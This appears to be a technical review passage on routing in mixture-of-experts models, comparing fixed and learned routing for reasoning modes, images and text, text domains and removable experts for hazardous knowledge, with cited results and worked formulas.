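A router can in principle identify the task. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a one-layer transformer for sentences that state facts in fixed patterns, such as "X is in Y". One attention head computes a vector that depends only on the pattern, and another computes one that depends only on the subject X. The pattern vectors are linearly independent, so a linear router can send each pattern to the expert for its task. That expert looks up Y, and the expert's size depends only on the patterns and facts of its own task.

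The construction requires the tasks' patterns to differ from the first words onward. In the paper's example, "Paris is in France" and "English is spoken widely in Canada" belong to different tasks, but both begin with a subject and "is", so the pattern up to that point does not determine which expert the router should use. A control token placed before the response avoids this ambiguity.

Training also failed to find such a solution in the paper's experiments. Nandakumar and colleagues trained one-layer models on generated sentences about relations from a database of facts. With next-token prediction alone, or with a balancing loss added, the tokens of each task spread over several experts. The tasks separated clearly only when another loss term trained the router to choose the correct expert, as in Metis-HOME. All three versions had similar accuracy, so a model trained without that term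 had little accuracy to gain by separating the tasks.

Choosing among experts also has a statistical cost. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, proves an upper bound on the expected error after training on $n$ examples. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

$$\varepsilon^2 + \frac{P}{n} + \frac{B\,T\,k\log(eN/k)}{n}.$$

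Here $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best model of this type, $P$ is the number of parameters active per token, $B$ the number of blocks and $T$ the number of tokens in an input. The last term comes from counting routing patterns. There are at most $(eN/k)^k$ ways to choose $k$ of $N$ experts, and the model makes that choice for every token in every block.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, $k\log(eN/k)$ is about 30, so an input of 1,000 tokens adds about 1.4 million to the numerator, compared with 3.3 billion active parameters. The constants are unknown, but this suggests that routing adds little to the bound even in the worst case, and Zoubeirou a Mayaki expects it to add less in practice. A learned router that picks one of two experts per response has only two patterns, which add $\log 2$, or about 0.7. A fixed rule adds nothing, so the bound gives little reason to replace a learned router with a rule.

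### What a fixed rule removes and what it gives up

A fixed rule needs no router parameters, but this saves almost nothing. Qwen3-4B with two experts in every block has 6.71 billion parameters, and a linear router in each block would add only 184,320 in total.

A bigger advantage is not needing a balancing loss. Developers don't have to tune its strength or the amount of text it covers, and it can't push examples of one behaviour into another behaviour's expert. Routing can't collapse as long as every label occurs in the training data, although the expert for a rare label may still get too little training. Routing also can't drift, because both passes over a response use the same label and run the same expert.

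The choices are also easy to explain and check. Wang and colleagues could test Path-Lock Expert's rule because they knew the correct expert for every training example. With a learned router, researchers have to work out the experts' roles after training, and the studies of topics show that different methods can give different answers.

But the developer loses divisions that nobody thought to label. Few people would have planned separate experts for Java and front-end web code, or known which layers should separate Swahili from other languages. A rule that applies in every block also separates the behaviours in layers where sharing experts might work better.

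Path-Lock Expert also loses the ability to combine experts within a response. An ordinary router can run a general expert beside a specialised one and change the mixture at the next token. The tests with eight languages suggest that losing this ability hurts performance, since a rule that covered every token did worse than learned routing. The effect may be smaller for an upcycled model like Path-Lock Expert, because both experts start with everything the dense model had learned about ordinary words, digits and punctuation. A developer could also apply the rule only to some tokens, as Falke and colleagues did, but the learned part of the router would then need balancing again.

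## Separate experts for images and text

Images and text provide a cleaner test of fixed against learned routing than reasoning modes do, because the label is never missing or wrong. A model that accepts images usually cuts each one into small squares, called patches, and converts every patch into a vector of the same width as a word's. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, becomes 256 tokens. The software that assembles the input records which tokens came from an image, so a fixed rule can use each token's modality (the type of data, such as image, text or sound) without extra computation. In most direct comparisons, the fixed rule and the learned router performed about equally well. Learned routing won most clearly in a comparison where it had four times as many experts as the fixed rule.

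### One feed-forward layer per modality

The simplest design resembles Path-Lock Expert, except that each token's modality, rather than a flag in the prompt, selects the expert. Each block has one feed-forward layer for image tokens and another for text tokens, and all tokens share the attention layers. *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of the main types of multimodal expert model. The design goes back to VLMo, a vision-language model that Bao and others introduced in 2021 as a "mixture of modality experts".

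A captioned picture contains both kinds of token, so a single example normally trains both experts, unlike in Path-Lock Expert. When the model generates the word "dog", attention lets it use the vectors that the image expert helped produce for the patches showing the dog, and the gradient travels back along the same path. In a model that generates only text, this is almost the only way the image expert learns, because the image tokens have no loss of their own. The image expert in the last block therefore has almost no effect on the text, since no later attention layer can pass its output to the text tokens. A fixed rule that sends only image tokens to this expert wastes its weights, but a learned router could use them for text.

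### Fixed against learned routing

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained models from scratch on captioned images, documents that mix images with text, and plain text. They compared a version with a learned router, which chose one of eight experts for each token, to a fixed version with one image expert and one text expert. They did this at several model sizes and amounts of training data, and the sparse models in the study used between 275 million and 3.35 billion parameters per token. The learned version consistently reached a lower loss on captions and mixed documents. The researchers call the difference significant, though the main text shows it only as curves and doesn't give a number.

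The comparison favoured learned routing because that version had eight experts and the fixed version had two. Each token runs one feed-forward layer in both versions, so the computation is the same if the layers are the same size. But eight experts store four times as many feed-forward weights as two, and extra weights help by themselves. In the same study, models with eight experts beat dense models that did the same computation per token, especially at small sizes. Learned routing may still be better, but a fair test would give the fixed version eight experts as well, for instance four per modality.

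An older experiment, in *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2022), comes close to that. The models were trained at Google to match images with captions. Each expert layer had 32 experts and ran one per token. In the standard version, a single router chose among all 32. In another, a rule reserved 5 experts for text and 27 for images, and a learned router chose within each pool. When tested on classifying photographs without further training, the standard version scored 56.9% and the divided one 56.8%, well inside the margin of error. With the same total number of experts, fixing the split between images and text doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, at least if a learned router still chooses within each pool.

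The result may also depend on how much training the router gets. In *MoEMB*, Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026) upcycled a dense two-billion-parameter embedding model in two ways. Embedding models turn images, videos and documents into vectors for search. The dense model averaged 63.6 across 78 tasks. The version with one copy of each feed-forward layer per modality, chosen by a fixed rule, averaged 64.2. The version with the layers split and copied into experts, chosen by a new learned router, averaged 63.1, although it used more parameters per token (3.0 billion against 2.2 billion).

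Cui and colleagues suspect that they had too little training data to train a good router. This is plausible because a fixed rule gives the right label from the first step, while a new router has to learn its choices. A model with a pretrained router scored far higher, at 70.4, and freezing that router worked as well as training it further. But this model has about 35 billion parameters in total, so most of the improvement could come from its size. The upcycled versions also differ by only about a point, which is too little to be conclusive.

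### How images crowded out text

The divided version of LIMoE trained more stably. Each image had 196 tokens and each caption only 16. Each expert could process a set number of tokens, and any excess skipped the layer. Without intervention, the router tended to send all the text to one expert. Text made up 7.5% of the tokens, but an equal share for one of 32 experts is 3.1%. If that expert had no capacity beyond its equal share, about 59% of the text would have skipped the layer.

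The usual load-balancing losses barely penalize this problem, because most of the tokens are image tokens. Mustafa and colleagues found that a router could drop every text token and still come within 0.5% of the best possible value of one such loss. A version of the model trained with only the usual losses scored 17.5% on the photograph test.

Their remedy was to add losses for each modality separately. For $n$ text tokens, let $p_i$ be the router's probabilities for token $i$, $\bar p$ their average over all the text, and $H$ the entropy, which is low when one expert has nearly all the probability and high when many share it. Leaving out the weights of the two terms, the extra loss is

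$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) + \max\big(0,\ \log S - H(\bar p)\big).$$

The first term makes the router concentrate its probability on a few experts for each token. The second makes the text as a whole use at least about $S$ experts. With these losses, accuracy rose to 57.2%. The extra losses also raised accuracy from 26.8% to 40.7% when images and captions had 16 tokens each, so the imbalance in token counts was not the only cause of the problem.

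Separate pools needed none of this, because image tokens could not go to the text experts. This advantage matters less today. Shukor and colleagues, for example, used software that lets each expert process every token it receives, so the model drops no text tokens.

### Do learned routers separate images from text?

Some of LIMoE's experts came to process mostly one modality, while others handled both. Shukor and colleagues measured the separation layer by layer in a model that runs one billion parameters per token. If a fraction $p$ of an expert's tokens are image tokens, its specialisation score is

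$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

An expert that receives an even mixture of image and text tokens scores 0, one with 90% image tokens scores 0.53, and one with a single modality scores 1. The average score was high in the first layers, fell in the middle ones, and rose again towards the end. The paper suggests that the middle layers process meanings that images and text share. The last layers' output for image tokens has little effect on the text the model predicts, so the rise at the end may occur simply because the router can send those tokens to separate experts without raising the loss.

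Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, found almost no separation between images and text. Their models, with up to 8.3 billion parameters, have 16 experts per block and run two per token, plus one that is always on. The paper compares how often image data and text data use each expert by calculating the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical use and 1 for no overlap. If both modalities count equally, this divergence equals the average of $1 - H(p)$ over the experts, weighted by use, so it is nearly the same as the specialisation score. In the largest model it was 0.003–0.004, which corresponds to experts whose tokens are typically split about 53 to 47 between the modalities.

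They think the load-balancing loss may be responsible, which would fit the earlier finding that strict balancing prevents specialisation. Their models also differ from those of Shukor and colleagues in other ways, including that they generate images as well as text. (An appendix to the paper suggests that routing isolates the modalities from one another, but the direct measurement shows the opposite.)

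Sharing experts had a cost in these models. Khandelwal and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss on each modality. With only two modalities and no repeated data, it reduces to

$$L_m = E_m + \frac{A_m}{\big(N e^{c_m(1-h_m)}\big)^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{B_m}{\big(D_m e^{v_m(1-h_m)}\big)^{\beta_m}}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D_m$ the amount of data in modality $m$, and $h_m$ that modality's share of the mixture. $c_m$ measures how the other modality changes the capacity available to modality $m$, and $v_m$ measures how it changes the value of modality $m$'s data. For text alongside images they found $c = -0.46$ and $v = -0.56$, and for images alongside text, $c = -0.85$ and $v = -0.58$. In an even mixture, the formula therefore gives the same loss on text as it would for a text-only model with 80% of the parameters and 76% of the text. For images, the figures are 65% and 75%.

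The evidence that images and text compete for capacity is stronger than the evidence that combining them makes the data less valuable. Removing the capacity terms increased the formula's typical error by 38%, while removing the transfer terms left it about the same. Neither result shows that separate experts would help, because reserving an expert for images also takes capacity away from text.

### Separating language from driving

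A fixed rule can also send image and text tokens to one expert and movement tokens to another, as in the driving model described in *VECTOR-Drive* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The model starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and both experts begin as copies of its feed-forward layers. The movement expert processes the tokens for the car's speed and heading, the point it should reach, and its planned path. The path begins as random noise, and the model refines it in ten steps into 20 points, one metre apart. All tokens share the attention layers, so the path can depend on a pedestrian in the image or an instruction in the text.

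The team tested the model on 220 simulated routes, along with several altered versions. The route counts here follow from the reported success rates:

| Version | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, fixed rule | 88.91 | 158 |
| Learned routing | 88.85 | 158 |
| One expert for all tokens | 87.67 | 155 |
| Movement tokens have only coarse access to images and language | 86.67 | 150 |
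| Two experts, all parts trained together from the start | 85.67 | 152 |
| No movement expert | 83.33 | 141 |

The rule and the learned router performed equally well. Zhao and colleagues kept the rule because it needs no router weights or balancing loss.

The evidence that two experts are better than one is weak, since a difference of three routes out of 220 could easily be chance. The model completed eight fewer routes when the connection between movement and the other tokens was weakened. The order of training also seems to matter. The full model first learns language and scene understanding, then movement with the language expert frozen, and finally everything together. Without the first two stages, it completed six fewer routes, twice the drop from merging the experts. Separate experts make such a schedule easy, because a developer can freeze one while training the other.

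### Separating the attention weights too

Mixture-of-Transformers goes further and gives each modality its own attention weights as well as its own feed-forward layers. Khandelwal and colleagues list it among the designs that reduce harmful transfer between modalities. The tokens can still exchange information. If token $i$ is text and token $j$ an image patch, attention compares them through

$$\big(x_i W_Q^{\text{text}}\big)\cdot\big(x_j W_K^{\text{image}}\big),$$

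where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices. Each modality has its own translation into the space where attention makes its comparisons. In a model with the dimensions of Qwen3-4B, separating the attention matrices as well would raise the total from 6.71 to 7.65 billion parameters, with no extra computation per token.

LIMoE's baselines give a rough idea of how much such a split could help. A dense model that shared all its main layers between images and captions scored 49.8% on the photograph test, while two separate dense models, one for each modality, scored 54.7%. LIMoE scored 56.9% with shared attention. Much of the benefit therefore seems to be available without separate attention weights, although LIMoE also had many more feed-forward weights than either baseline. The baselines also don't show which part of the dense model needed splitting, because the two-model version separated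 everything.

In most of the large multimodal models that Zheng and colleagues survey, training determines how the experts are divided between images and text. DeepSeek-VL2 and Kimi K2.5 first process images with a separate encoder, then pass the result through a language model's experts. ERNIE 5.0 trains on text, images, video and sound with a router that does not take modality into account.

### Where a correct label divides the work badly

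A typed mathematics problem and a picture of the same problem have different modality labels, but solving them takes the same knowledge. In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) turned the MATH500 problems into clear images and gave them to Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has a learned router. The model solved 92.8% of the typed problems but 87.4–89.0% of the pictured ones, depending on the images' visual complexity. When it failed a pictured problem that it had solved in typed form, the cause was faulty reasoning in about 70% of cases and misreading in the rest.

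Xu and colleagues looked for experts that ran much more often on images than on text, and for experts that ran much more often on mathematics than on general text. The image experts were mostly in the first and last layers, and the mathematics experts were mostly in the middle. In those middle layers, images used a different mixture of experts from the equivalent text. The difference was larger for more complex images, on which the model was also least accurate. They call this routing distraction, meaning that an image draws tokens away from the experts the task needs.

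They tested the idea by raising the router's scores for the mathematics experts by half a standard deviation. Accuracy on problems presented as images rose from 88.2% to 89.4%, closing about a quarter of the gap with typed problems. Giving the same boost to randomly chosen experts lowered accuracy to 85.2%. In another model, Kimi-VL, the boost raised accuracy from 35.4% to 38.6% on a set of geometry and function problems. This is decent evidence that the choice of experts matters, but weaker evidence that images cause the bad choices, because the main results apply the boost only to problems with images, and typed problems might benefit too. The team acknowledges that it has not strictly established the cause.

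A fixed modality rule would make this partial separation complete. No image token would pass through the text expert, so the image expert could learn any mathematics it needed only from images. The written solution would still use the text expert, but it would depend on image vectors that the text expert had never processed.

Another of their experiments suggests that much of this learning would be duplicated. They showed the model an image of a digit followed by a typed sum, such as a picture of a 3 and then "+ 2 =". They subtracted the vector for a typed 3 from the image's vectors and added the vector for another typed digit. When they did this in the middle layers, the model gave the answer for the new digit more than 90% of the time. Those layers represent a pictured 3 and a typed 3 in much the same way, so separate experts would both have to learn what to do with a 3. A rule that covered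 every token had the same drawback in the tests with eight languages.

The label can also group different tasks together. Khandelwal and colleagues fitted their formula separately to describing images and generating them, and found that training on text helped description ($v = +0.40$) but hurt generation ($v = -0.72$). A modality rule sends image tokens to the same expert for both tasks. Even "mathematics" can be too broad a category. Xu and colleagues identified experts using school arithmetic, but boosting those experts hardly helped Qwen3-VL with geometry and functions and made Llama 4 Scout slightly worse.

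Images seem to need some experts of their own. When the boost for Qwen3-VL covered the early layers as well as the middle ones, the average gain over six benchmarks fell from 1.5 points to 0.5, probably because the boost displaced experts that process visual detail. A better fixed rule might therefore separate images from text only in the early blocks and let them share experts in the middle blocks, where they have the most in common.

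## Separate experts for text domains and tasks

It is always clear whether a token came from an image, but the domain of a text is often unclear. A doctor's blog post about a court case could count as medicine, law or ordinary web text. To give each domain its own expert, someone therefore has to define the boundaries between domains and provide a fallback for texts with missing or wrong labels.

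### One expert per source of text

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, trained language models from scratch on eight collections of English text: newswire sentences, news articles, web pages, court opinions, medical papers, computer science papers, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. A document's label is the collection it came from. Every block has eight feed-forward experts, and in training the label determines which one processes the whole sequence, much as the mode flag does in Path-Lock Expert. All domains share the attention layers. In early tests, alternating expert blocks with shared ones made the model worse, especially on the most distinctive domains.

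For a text without a label, DEMix estimates the domain from the words so far. Let $P_j$ be the probabilities that the model gives when it runs expert $j$ in every block, and let $q_j$ be the prior, the weight that domain $j$ has before the model reads anything. After the words $x$, Bayes' rule gives each expert the weight

$$w_j = \frac{q_j\,P_j(x)}{\sum_i q_i\,P_i(x)}, \qquad P(\text{next word}) = \sum_j w_j\,P_j(\text{next word} \mid x).$$

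Suppose a medical expert and a news expert have equal priors. The medical expert gives the opening words a probability of 0.006 and the news expert gives them 0.001, so their weights are 6/7 and 1/7. If the medical expert then gives "dose" a probability of 0.30 and the news expert gives it 0.02, the mixture gives it 0.26. With a prior of 0.9 for news, the medical expert's weight would be 0.4 and "dose" would get 0.13.

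If one expert gives each token 10% more probability than another does, it gives a 100-token passage almost 14,000 times more probability. The prior therefore matters mostly at the start of a passage, and after that the mixture often amounts to picking one expert. Gururangan and colleagues tried a uniform prior, one that the model updates as it processes the text, and one estimated in advance from about 100,000 tokens of similar text. The method adds no parameters, but the text must run through every expert that might matter, which can take up to eight times the computation.

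### Known and new domains

The table shows average perplexity (lower is better) on the eight training domains and on eight new ones, including tweets, old books, contracts and computer code. Sizes count the parameters used per token. For each new domain, the single expert is whichever of the eight did best on it, and the mixture uses the prior estimated in advance.

| Model | Known, 125 million | Known, 1.3 billion | New, 125 million | New, 1.3 billion |
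|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal data per domain | 19.9 | 13.6 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| Dense, label added to the text | 19.2 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 18.0 |
| DEMix, single expert | 18.4 | 13.8 | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| DEMix, experts mixed | 17.8 | 13.4 | 21.4 | 17.0 |

Separate experts help the small model a lot and the large one very little. At 1.3 billion parameters, a dense model given the domain label as an extra token does as well on known domains as the mixture, which stores 7 billion parameters. All models had the same training time, so each expert was trained on only an eighth of the text. A large dense model can also apparently keep the domains apart without separate experts, which fits the earlier evidence that interference weakens as models grow.

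On new domains, even the best single expert is much worse than a dense model. Mixing experts closes this gap, but at the larger size the mixture only matches the dense model. With a uniform prior, the mixture scores 18.7, worse than the dense model. With a prior updated as the model processes the text, it scores 17.1 and requires no sample text.

Choosing the expert by label also works better on some known domains than on others. Compared with an ordinary dense model at the larger size, it lowered perplexity on reviews from 14.0 to 12.6 and on computer science papers from 13.5 to 12.2, but raised it on web pages, news articles and Reddit. Gururangan and colleagues think that these three domains are broad and overlap with others, so separating their weights hurts performance more. The amount of training data also explains part of the increase. This dense model did not see equal amounts of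 each domain, and Reddit makes up a third of the corpus and news articles a fifth, so it probably trained on more of both than their experts did. That can't explain the increase on web pages, which are only 9% of the corpus.

### Adding and removing experts

To add a domain, they copied the expert closest to it and trained only the copy, for an hour on eight processors. Adding experts for all eight new domains cut the large model's perplexity on those domains from 17.0 to 12.5 and left its perplexity on the old domains at 13.4. Training a dense model further on a new domain made it steadily worse on the old ones.

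Removing an expert tests how much domain knowledge sits in its weights. In the small model, removing a domain's expert raised perplexity on that domain from 18.2 to 28.5 on average. A model retrained without the domain scored 30.6, so removing the expert produced about five sixths of the increase caused by never training on the domain. The remaining difference presumably comes from the shared weights, which every domain had trained, or from the other experts' overlap with the missing one. Gururangan and colleagues say that removal doesn't guarantee forgetting, which matters a great deal if the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge.

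### When related tasks need to share

As with images and text, a correct label can divide the work badly. Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, compared routing by label with a method called SMEAR, which averages the experts' weights instead of choosing an expert. If $\theta_i$ are the weights of expert $i$ and $p_i$ is the router's score for it, with the scores summing to one, the input passes through a single merged expert with weights

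$$\bar\theta = \sum_i p_i\,\theta_i.$$

The router scores each input once. With eight experts and 128 tokens, the averaging adds about 3% to the computation needed to run one expert. The averaging mainly helps training. Every expert contributes to the output, unlike in ordinary routing, so the gradient for every score is exact.

The experts in these tests were small adapters on frozen pretrained models. One model, Google's T5, learned eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The other, an image classifier, learned to recognise objects in six styles of picture, such as photographs and sketches.

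| Routing | Language tasks | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One expert per label | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary learned router | 78.2 | 60.0 |
| One shared expert, same total parameters | 80.2 | 60.8 |
| Learned combination of experts for each label | 81.0 | 61.9 |
| SMEAR | 81.6 | 62.0 |

SMEAR beat routing by label by 3.1 points on language and 0.6 on pictures. The paper's text gives the language margin as 2.7%, which doesn't match its table. The language scores vary by about a point between runs, so the language difference is probably real.

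Muqeeth and colleagues attribute SMEAR's advantage over routing by label to the fact that some tasks gain from sharing an expert, which the labels prevent. They had already found that routing by label improved when RTE and MNLI, two tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, shared an expert. In one of SMEAR's routers, these two tasks also came to share experts with MRPC, another sentence-comparison task. The scores for individual tasks support this explanation. Over nine tenths of SMEAR's margin comes from MRPC and two other tasks with little training data, each of which had its own expert when routed by label. On RTE, which has even less training data but shared its expert, routing by label did slightly better than SMEAR.

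Latent Skills, in the fourth row of the table, also needs the task label, but it learns which experts each task should use. It comes within a point of SMEAR on both benchmarks, so the label was useful, and the mistake was to give each label exactly one expert.

SMEAR is a poor choice for keeping behaviours separate, though, because every example updates every expert whose score is above zero. If $g$ is the gradient for the merged weights, expert $i$ receives $p_i g$, where $p_i$ is its score. *Model Merging* (2026) places SMEAR in a family of methods that combine components according to the input. One of these methods picks adapters from an existing library without retraining.

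### Experts whose owners keep their data

A hospital or publisher may want to help improve a shared model but be legally unable to share its texts. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed a model for this case. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text and simulated seven data owners, with collections such as news, code, mathematics and academic papers.

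Each owner receives the public model and builds a two-expert version, copying both experts from the public feed-forward layers. The owner freezes one copy and all the attention layers, then trains the other copy on private text. Every owner's expert learns to work with the same frozen public expert, which keeps the owners' experts roughly compatible with each other. Experts trained in complete isolation become too different to work in one model.

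The router needs no joint training either. Its matrix has a row $r_i$ for each expert, which scores a token's vector $x$ as $r_i \cdot x$. An owner starts the row from the average embedding of 1,000 private documents and trains it together with the expert, while the public row stays frozen. To combine the experts, a developer stacks the rows. Two private experts have never competed with each other at that point, so during training each has a negative bias $b_i$ and wins a token from the public expert only if

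$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x.$$

This should make the model use each expert only for tokens that clearly resemble that expert's data. The finished model runs four of its eight experts per token, and the user doesn't need to supply a label.

A smaller version with four experts had an average score of 46.7 over 24 tasks. The average fell to 45.8 without the bias, to 44.4 without the bias or the document embeddings, and to 38.8 without the training beside a frozen public expert. Tuning the router afterwards on public text that resembles the private collections raised the original 46.7 to 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data in one place scored 51.5, but used about twice as much training computation. With equal computation, which allowed only half the data, it scored 46.3.

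Shi and colleagues also measured how much wrong labels lower scores. They used a language model to classify each question by domain and sent the question to the matching specialist, a complete dense model. The mathematics specialist alone scored 50.4 on mathematics tests. With an OLMo model as the classifier, the score was 41.5, and with a Llama model it was 21.5. The code specialist scored only 6.0 on those tests, so a misdirected question is likely to be answered wrongly. FlexOlmo scored 50.7, probably because it runs several experts at once and chooses again for each token in each layer, so one bad choice has less effect.

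Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and barely affected other tasks. Removal is also more complete than in DEMix. Owners never change the attention layers, so deleting an expert and its router row removes all the weights trained directly on the owner's text. The optional router tuning may leave a faint trace, since the owner's data helps to select the public text it uses. While the expert is in place, the model can leak some of the owner's text. Given the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics collection, FlexOlmo produced a close match for 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on the collection.

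Freezing the attention layers stops working when the experts have to learn new behaviour as well as new knowledge. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety on top of a finished chat model, and found that freezing the shared layers significantly limited the experts' performance. They therefore unfroze the embedding and output head during fine-tuning and the attention layers during reinforcement learning, then averaged the different versions of the shared weights. The combined model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 47.8 for a dense model retrained on all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data. Repeating an earlier training stage as well raised the dense model's score to 50.5.

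Adding new experts did little harm to the existing ones. The safety expert raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0, while mathematics stayed at about 56. But the chat score, which had no new expert, fell from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7 in the combined model, compared with 43.9 in the retrained dense model. Knowledge and reasoning also had no new expert, but their scores hardly changed. Averaging the shared weights also means that an expert can't be removed cleanly, as it can in FlexOlmo, because some effects of its training remain in those weights. Training changed the embedding and output head for all four experts, and also the attention layers for the mathematics and code experts, which had reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues' results are a good reason for Path-Lock Expert to train its attention layers rather than freeze them, since reasoning and direct answering are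 also behaviours.

### Letting documents define the domains

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, dispense with labels altogether. They assume only that the tokens of one document usually belong to the same domain. EMO has 127 routed experts in each layer and one more that always runs. In training, the router first selects a pool of $d$ experts for the whole document, those with the highest average probability over its $T$ tokens:

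$$\mathcal{D} = \mathrm{Top}_d\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the router's distribution for token $t$. Each token then chooses its own experts from that pool. Different documents can have overlapping pools, so two related subjects can share some experts and keep others to themselves.

EMO freezes no parameters, and its experts stay compatible because they train together from the start. It computes the load-balancing penalty over many documents, since local balancing would conflict with the pools. It also varies the pool size randomly between documents. A version that always used pools of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts, 29.6% with 8 and 33.6% with all of them. Random pool sizes raised these scores to 37.0%, 33.7% and 38.1%.

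The main model trained on a trillion tokens and uses one billion of its 14 billion parameters per token. A developer who needs only one subject can run a few example questions through it, keep the experts with the highest average router probabilities, and delete the rest. With a separate selection for each group of subjects, the MMLU scores were:

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU |
|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% |
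| 32 | 41.4% |
| 16 | 39.9% |
| 8 | 36.1% |

Guessing gives 25%, so cutting the model to 16 experts removes about a sixth of its accuracy above chance. An ordinary mixture of experts lost about 10 points with 32 experts and 15 with 16. In exchange, the whole EMO model scores 0.8 to 1.9 points below the ordinary one on four of five sets of tests, though slightly above it on MMLU.

The averages leave out the miscellaneous "other" category, where small selections of experts fail. In a shorter training run, 32 or 8 of EMO's experts did worse on it than models of the same size trained from scratch. Its questions are too varied to rely on the same small set of experts. The experiments also measure only how well the model handles a subject after the other experts are removed. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off the experts for spam or adult content, but they did not test how much of a subject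 remains after its own experts are removed.

### How many categories to use

The trade-off between interference and scarce data also determines how narrow the categories should be. Suppose that the best values of a single weight for different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a developer divides them into $K$ equal groups with one expert each. Sharing within a group causes an average squared error of $1/(12K^2)$. If an expert trained on all the data would have a random error of variance $v$, one with a $K$th of the data has $Kv$. With $v = 1/384$, the errors in thousandths are:

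| Experts | Error from sharing | Error from scarce data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3 | 2.6 | 85.9 |
| 2 | 20.8 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 20.8 | 22.1 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 41.7 | 42.0 |

Four experts are best here. The best number is $(6v)^{-1/3}$, so eight times as much data would only double it.

Experiments that train a whole model per domain show a similar pattern. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) grouped text automatically into 4, 16 or 64 domains and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model for each, starting from shared pretraining. Four domains gave the best accuracy after little shared pretraining, but 16 did as well after more, presumably because each specialist had less left to learn from its small share of the text. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (2023) also grouped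 text automatically, and the groups became more specific as their number grew. With 32 groups, models trained on generic groups, full of words like "just" and "love", did fairly well on other groups' text, while those trained on text about apps and phones did badly on all other groups' text.

By this reasoning, Path-Lock Expert should have enough data to train both experts, because it has only two categories, each with plenty of examples, and both experts start from a trained model. Adding an expert for every subject within each mode would soon divide the data too finely, unless related subjects could share experts as they do in EMO.

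## Removable experts for hazardous knowledge

Detailed knowledge of viruses can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. A developer may want to offer it to a vetted laboratory but leave it out of the version that everyone else uses. The developer can label the training texts, but can't expect someone planning an attack to disclose the purpose of a request. So the developer trains the hazardous knowledge into separate weights and deletes them before releasing the public version, instead of choosing an expert for each request.

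The obvious alternative is to filter hazardous texts out of the training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*) filtered out texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cut a model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by a third. But a filter lets through whatever its classifier misses, and each training run produces only one version of the model. Nardo (2025) notes in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* that a developer who wants a version for every combination of $N$ kinds of hazardous knowledge would need $2^N$ training runs. Unlearning, which adjusts a finished model until it does badly on hazardous questions, takes much less compute but is usually easy to undo.

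### Choosing which weights learn from each example

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the developer decide which weights each training example may update. For a layer with output $a$ and a mask $m$ of ones and zeros, their code passes on

$$a' = m \odot a + (1-m)\odot \mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $\mathrm{stop}$ leaves a value unchanged but blocks its gradient. The two terms add up to $a$, so the prediction is the same as without the mask, but the gradient flows back only where $m$ is one. Path-Lock Expert's unused expert also gets no gradient, because it doesn't run. With gradient routing, a weight can contribute to a prediction without learning from it.

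Cloud and colleagues tested this kind of removal on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added extra neurons to some layers and trained the model so that chosen words in the forest stories mainly updated those neurons. After training, they deleted the added neurons. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When all the forest stories were labelled, filtering was the most effective at keeping the model from regaining that ability when it was retrained on forest stories.

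They also tried separate experts in the style of DEMix, one for labelled forest stories and one for everything else. When any forest stories were unlabelled, deleting the forest expert improved predictions on forest stories. The other expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the difference to an effect they call absorption. Suppose the extra neurons have learned from labelled stories which words tend to follow "forest". When the model trains on an unlabelled forest story, these neurons also run and already predict those words, so the remaining weights have little error to learn from. A DEMix expert can't absorb anything this way, because it never runs on unlabelled text.

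Absorption can extend beyond the labelled examples. When researchers routed only the word "California" to one entry of the residual stream, that entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

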